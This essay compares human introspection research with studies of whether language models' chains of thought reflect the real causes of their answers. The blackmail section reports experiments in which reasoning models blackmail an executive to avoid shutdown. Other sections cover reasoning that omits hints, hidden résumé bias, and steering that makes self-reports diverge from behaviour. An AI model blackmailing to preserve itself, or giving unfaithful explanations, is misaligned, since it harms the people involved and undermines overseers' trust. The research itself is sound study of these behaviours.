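A deliberate training experiment is usually better than a natural experiment when the outcome is a property of the whole model and the researcher can afford to train several copies. Suppose she starts with 20 copies of a small model, each with a different seed. She trains ten, chosen at random, on documents that describe what safety tests look like, and the other ten on documents of the same length about something else. If refusal rates within each group have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 1.8 points, so a true difference of 6 points would be easy to detect.

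Lesci and colleagues rejected the equivalent experiment, training separate models with different tokenisers, partly because of its cost. They also point out that retraining estimates the average effect across models of a given kind, whereas they wanted to know the effect in one particular model. The average would matter more to a developer choosing a vocabulary for the next model, but somebody investigating a model already in use would care more about the effect in that model, and could learn about it from a natural experiment in its training.

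Deliberate training also doesn't remove the need for the exclusion restriction. Only the documents were assigned at random, not the model's awareness, and documents about safety tests may also teach a model that well-behaved models refuse. One remedy is to choose an outcome that the documents are unlikely to affect except through awareness, as Hua and colleagues did when they used type hints instead of refusals. To study refusal itself, the researcher could train ten more copies on documents about well-behaved models that never mention tests. If those copies refuse as often as the first ten without getting better at recognising tests, there is good reason to doubt that awareness caused the increase.

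## Stated reasons as candidate causes

An easier way to find out why somebody refused is to ask them. The woman at the ladder might say "I was afraid", and a reasoning model might write that the request looks like a test. Researchers can test each stated reason like any other candidate mediator. But stating a reason is also an event, which has its own causes and may have effects.

The stated reason may be true, meaning that the notice made the woman afraid and her fear made her refuse to climb the ladder. Stating it may also influence what she does later, whether or not it is true. Having told a colleague that she is afraid of ladders, she may refuse the next one to be consistent. Or the reason may merely accompany the behaviour, as it would if a cracked rung made her refuse and she then picked fear because it sounded plausible.

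People usually explain an action after taking it, so the explanation can't have caused that action. A model's chain of thought, however, comes before its answer, so it can be a mediator.

### Causes that people do not mention

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were cues for a later task. For example, "ocean–moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues raised the share of students who gave the target word, on average from 10% to 20%.

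The researchers then asked the students why they had given each answer. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could remember nearly all of the pairs. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

Some of these explanations may have been right. If the cue stopped nobody from saying "Tide", half of the students who said it after the cue would have said it anyway. The experiment shows that the cue caused about half of the target answers, but not which ones. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But the number who claimed an influence ranged from 0% to 244% of the estimated number influenced, depending on the target word, so these students may have been guessing.

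People also credit causes that seem to have had no effect. In another experiment, 152 students read an extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what, which an onlooker could apply just as well.

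In their best-known example, they asked 52 passers-by to judge the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The passers-by chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everybody denied that it had mattered. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of this case are wrong about what we should expect introspection to reveal.

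The distinction between a cause and a mediator shows how that could happen. Suppose people examine the stockings from left to right, and the last pair feels softest because of its position. "It felt softer" would then correctly name the mediator but omit the cause. Failing to mention a cause is not evidence that somebody can't report the mediator. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show that people can never report such processes accurately.

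### Explaining a choice that nobody made

Because the word-pair experiment compares groups, it can't show that any one student's explanation was wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that can identify wrong explanations from individual people. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

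Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Adding the trials in which they said only afterwards that they had noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces did not affect the detection rate. In the other trials, people explained a choice they hadn't made, and raters judged these explanations to be as emotional, detailed and confident as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*.

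Some of the explanations can't be true. If someone chooses a blonde woman, receives the other photograph and says they chose it for the woman's dark hair, dark hair did not cause the choice. Other explanations may be true, because some participants mentioned a feature of the face they had really chosen, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. The experiment shows that people can give a fluent reason that had nothing to do with their choice, but not that they do so when nobody swaps the photographs.

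Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the same effect when 50 people compared pairs of AI responses. They failed to report 91% of 200 swaps. Some may have noticed without saying so, since pupil measurements in other research suggest that people sometimes register a swap they don't report.

A false reason may still affect what people do next. Wu cites studies in which swapped preferences for faces carried over into later choices, and reversed political attitudes shifted voting intentions. But a swap changes both what people believe they chose and what they say about it, so these results don't isolate the effect of stating a reason.

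### When people report accurately

In 1978, the psychologists Smith and Miller objected that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's claim as originally stated. Nisbett and Wilson attribute even accurate reports to a theory that happens to be correct, so such reports don't count against their claim. Smith and Miller also argued that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that makes it impossible for people to observe. In the word-pair experiment, for example, the effect of a cue is a difference between people who saw it and people who didn't, and no student could observe both groups.

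Smith and Miller reanalysed a study by Nisbett and Bellows and found clear evidence that its participants had access to their mental processes. They recommended asking under what conditions people have access, rather than whether they have it. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line vs. Memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, partially repeated the study and found a lack of access among participants who were forming an impression of somebody, but not among those who were memorising the information.

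In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed more generally that people can report what they were attending to, because it was in their short-term memory, but have to infer an answer when asked about something they never attended to. Thinking aloud during a task should therefore be more reliable than explaining it later. It should also leave their thinking unchanged, unless the instructions make them attend to something they would otherwise have ignored.

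Ericsson and Simon support this with studies of memory in which the mediator is a word. People who have learned to pair A with B, and B with C, then learn to pair A with C faster than other people do, apparently because B links the two. In early studies, researchers questioned people informally afterwards and found no sign that they knew they had used B. In 1966, Dean and Martin instead showed people each item again and asked what had come to mind when they first saw it. Most reported using at least one linking word. Fewer did in a group that practised the list ten more times, possibly because the association had become automatic.

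On Ericsson and Simon's account, the students who said "Tide" couldn't report the cue because "ocean–moon" never came to mind as they answered. Nisbett and Wilson would agree that the students couldn't report it, but the two sides explain accurate reports differently. Ericsson and Simon attribute them to memory, while Nisbett and Wilson attribute them to a correct theory of what causes behaviour. One test is whether participants identify the causes of their own behaviour better than onlookers who have the same outside information. If they do, they are using something more than a theory the onlookers share.

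### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers run a version of the word-pair experiment on language models. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that such hints could bias models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues intervened on the chain of thought itself, for example by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models also leave out hints that affect their answers.

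As in the word-pair experiment, an average effect doesn't identify the cause in individual cases. Suppose a model answers B 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. If the hint never stops the model from answering B when it otherwise would have, then 20 of every 50 B answers given with the hint would have occurred anyway. A chain of thought that omits the hint may be accurate in those cases. The hint caused the other 30, but we can't tell from a single answer which group it belongs to.

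### Why an answer can survive deletion

If a researcher deletes a model's written reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the reasoning, or it may have used it but had another way to reach the same answer. Replacing a step with a plausible false one can help distinguish these cases.

| Intervention | Model uses the text but has a backup | Model ignores the text |
|---|---|---|
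| Delete the text | Same answer | Same answer |
| Replace a step with a false one | Answer follows the false step | Same answer |

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies this idea to tasks in which an intermediate step implies a definite answer. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer. It fills in a list of six to eight true-or-false criteria and then gives a score. Suppose its entries imply a score of 5 and it gives 5. The researcher then changes an entry worth 2 points from true to false. If the model still gives 5, its score agreed with the original list but didn't depend on it. The paper measures how often scores match the original list and how often they also change to match the edited one. The gap between the two rates is how often the reasoning was consistent with the answer but didn't produce it.

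An answer may also change because the intervention damaged the model's reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses interventions that each have a known target answer, and counts an intervention as a success only if the model switches to that target.

Even an unchanged answer after a false step is ambiguous, because the model may notice and correct the mistake. It may also restate a deleted idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed this by *resampling*, or letting the model rewrite its reasoning many times from a chosen point and comparing the outcomes. In their scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times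 from each sentence.

To measure a sentence's effect, the researchers kept removing it until nothing similar appeared in the rest of the text. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", took about one to four attempts to eliminate. Removing them hardly changed the outcome. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes with and without them was about 0.001 to 0.003, which implies an average change of at most about 4 percentage points in the rate of blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned what to do had larger effects.

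These statements about survival therefore seem mostly to accompany the blackmail rather than cause it, much as written remarks about testing accounted for only a small share of refusals in QwQ-32B. But removing the statements doesn't remove the motive, because the prompt still describes the shutdown and the model could respond to it without saying so. Macar and colleagues accept that their result is not definitive evidence about self-preservation itself.

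Backups can also make resampling miss a sentence's effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier study of which sentences matter, lists this among the problems its analyses don't fully address.

The effect of replacement text can also depend on whether a person or the model wrote it. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, blackmail rates changed little. When they used sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point, the effects were much larger, and some sentences eliminated blackmail completely. A researcher who tried only handwritten sentences might wrongly conclude that the reasoning had no influence. But a sentence the model wrote may also propose a different plan, in which case the intervention is fat-handed because it changes more than the expressed doubt.

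### Text that carries a cause it does not name

An answer may depend on a chain of thought that omits the answer's original cause. *CASE* (2026) defines a chain of thought as faithful if the instruction influences the answer only through that text. This is complete mediation, meaning that the instruction has no direct effect on the answer. A chain of thought that never mentions a professor's hint would meet this definition if it carried the hint's entire effect, for example by emphasising facts that favour the hinted answer.

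Macar and colleagues found that reasoning can carry a hint's effect in this way. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model on 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint towards a wrong answer made the model choose that answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, first with the opening sentence of that chain of thought, then with the first two sentences, and so on. The model finished its reasoning 100 times from each point.

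This gives Y(0, M(1)), as activation patching does, but M is now text. The model computes new activations from the prompt without the hint, so the hint can influence Y only through the words in M.

The hinted answer became more common as the model received more of the text. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Across all the hinted reasoning, the word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, appeared 30% less often than in reasoning without a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and think it describes hinted answers better than the idea that the model chooses its answer first and then invents a justification.

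The gradual rise probably overstates the hint's average indirect effect, because the researchers chose only texts that had reached the hinted answer. Some of those runs might have reached it without the hint. A text that happened to argue for the same wrong answer without any hint would also push the model towards it. Transplanting such texts as a negative control would show how much of the rise was due to the hint.

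In another example, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, and changed only the name on the résumé to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity when explaining such decisions. Saying that the candidate was overqualified, among other statements, made rejection more likely. Some statements were more common for Black women than for White men, or the reverse, and these differences correlated with the statements' effects on the decision (0.25).

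A remark such as "overqualified" can therefore influence the decision even though the name partly determines whether the model makes that remark. A researcher who found that deleting the remark changed the decision would be right that the remark mattered, but would miss the bias that helped produce it.

In a regression-based mediation analysis, the appearance of such statements accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, although the mediation was significant for only five of eight résumés. Unlike resampling, this analysis assumes there are no unmeasured confounders. It can also attribute an effect to a sentence that only states a decision already reached. "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a rejection 99% of the time, but resampling showed that the sentence itself had a tiny effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

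### Reported and actual risk-taking

Developers can also ask a model about its general tendencies and use its answers to predict what it will do. This takes less work than testing its behaviour, but it assumes that the same internal variable produces both the answers and the behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

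To measure behaviour, they used two gambling tasks, in which the model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. Going further can bring a larger reward but risks a loss. To measure self-reports, they used a general personality questionnaire and one about specific risky activities. They added the same steering vector at the same layers and strength in the gambling tasks and the questionnaires. They counted a vector as effective if its effect was more than 3.5 standard deviations beyond the average effect of random vectors, in the intended direction.

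| Source of the vector | Tests in which it changed behaviour | Tests in which it changed self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent effects |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or personality traits | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Only vectors made from instructions reliably changed both. But the instructions contained phrases such as "Flip as many cards as possible", so these vectors might simply have made the model choose larger numbers. When the researchers removed the parts of the vectors that lay along 12 directions for quantities, wording and other surface features, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained (95% interval 18% to 47%).

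The vectors that changed behaviour were otherwise nearly at right angles to those that changed self-reports. Removing the part of each vector that it shared with the other kind left 92–102% of the original effect. The model may still produce behaviour and self-reports by partly shared routes, because much more of the effect disappeared when the researchers instead removed the other kind's directions from the model's activations throughout its computation. Some of that loss may have come from disrupting the model's ability to answer at all.

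Kocielnik and colleagues then combined one vector of each kind. When both pushed towards risk or both away from it, reported and actual risk moved together in 91% of cases. When the self-report vector was reversed, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69–89% depending on the model). The researchers could therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it gambled more.

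This is good evidence that an intervention can separate risk-taking from self-reports in these models, but the models may also lack a general tendency to take risks. Vectors made from choices in one gambling task kept only 7% of their effect in the other. A vector that increases risk-taking with cards therefore does little with balloons, so its failure to change questionnaire answers is not specific to self-reports.

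A model's self-reports may still predict its behaviour in ordinary use, even if steering can change one without the other. Similarly, holding a match to a thermometer heats it without warming the room, but the thermometer still normally indicates the room's temperature. To find out whether self-reports predict behaviour, researchers have to compare them without steering. According to Kocielnik and colleagues, earlier studies that did so found agreement only for some behaviours and in some contexts.

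### Rerunning a decision

People's reports and behaviour can also respond differently to the same intervention. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1967 experiment in which people with a fear of snakes heard what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up before electric shocks but stayed steady during pictures of snakes. Afterwards, they approached a live boa constrictor more closely than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeats, yet they did not report being less afraid. The experimenters could change only what people heard, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues could add the same internal change to their models when testing both reports and behaviour.

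A researcher also can't return a person to the moment before they gave a reason, change only the reason, and watch them decide again. Asking the person to repeat the decision doesn't achieve this, because they remember the first attempt. Johansson and colleagues could replace a photograph after a person made a choice, but they couldn't replace a thought the person had before choosing. Macar and colleagues could replace one sentence in a model's reasoning and run the rest of the decision 100 times.

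Researchers can also control whether a model's earlier reasoning is in its context when it explains a choice, whereas they can't delete a person's memory of their reasoning. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two responses, then told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false account in no more than 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. When Wu made the models give their first choice without any reasoning, acceptance by DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, while six still detected the false account almost every time. Some models therefore need their earlier reasoning in context to correct a false account.

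A model's explanation may also refer to a decision it never made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten options and later asked for its choice. The answers were spread across the ten options. Yet every run had the same transcript just after the instruction, and therefore the same internal state, so no run had settled on a particular option at that point. When the researchers instead placed a particular secret choice in the model's context, the model gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability.

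The explanations followed the same pattern. Once a model had named an option, it gave reasons that fitted that option. But if the researchers had supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the model reported that reason. A person who claims to have had a number in mind may be right, but an experimenter has no transcript of their thoughts to check the claim against.
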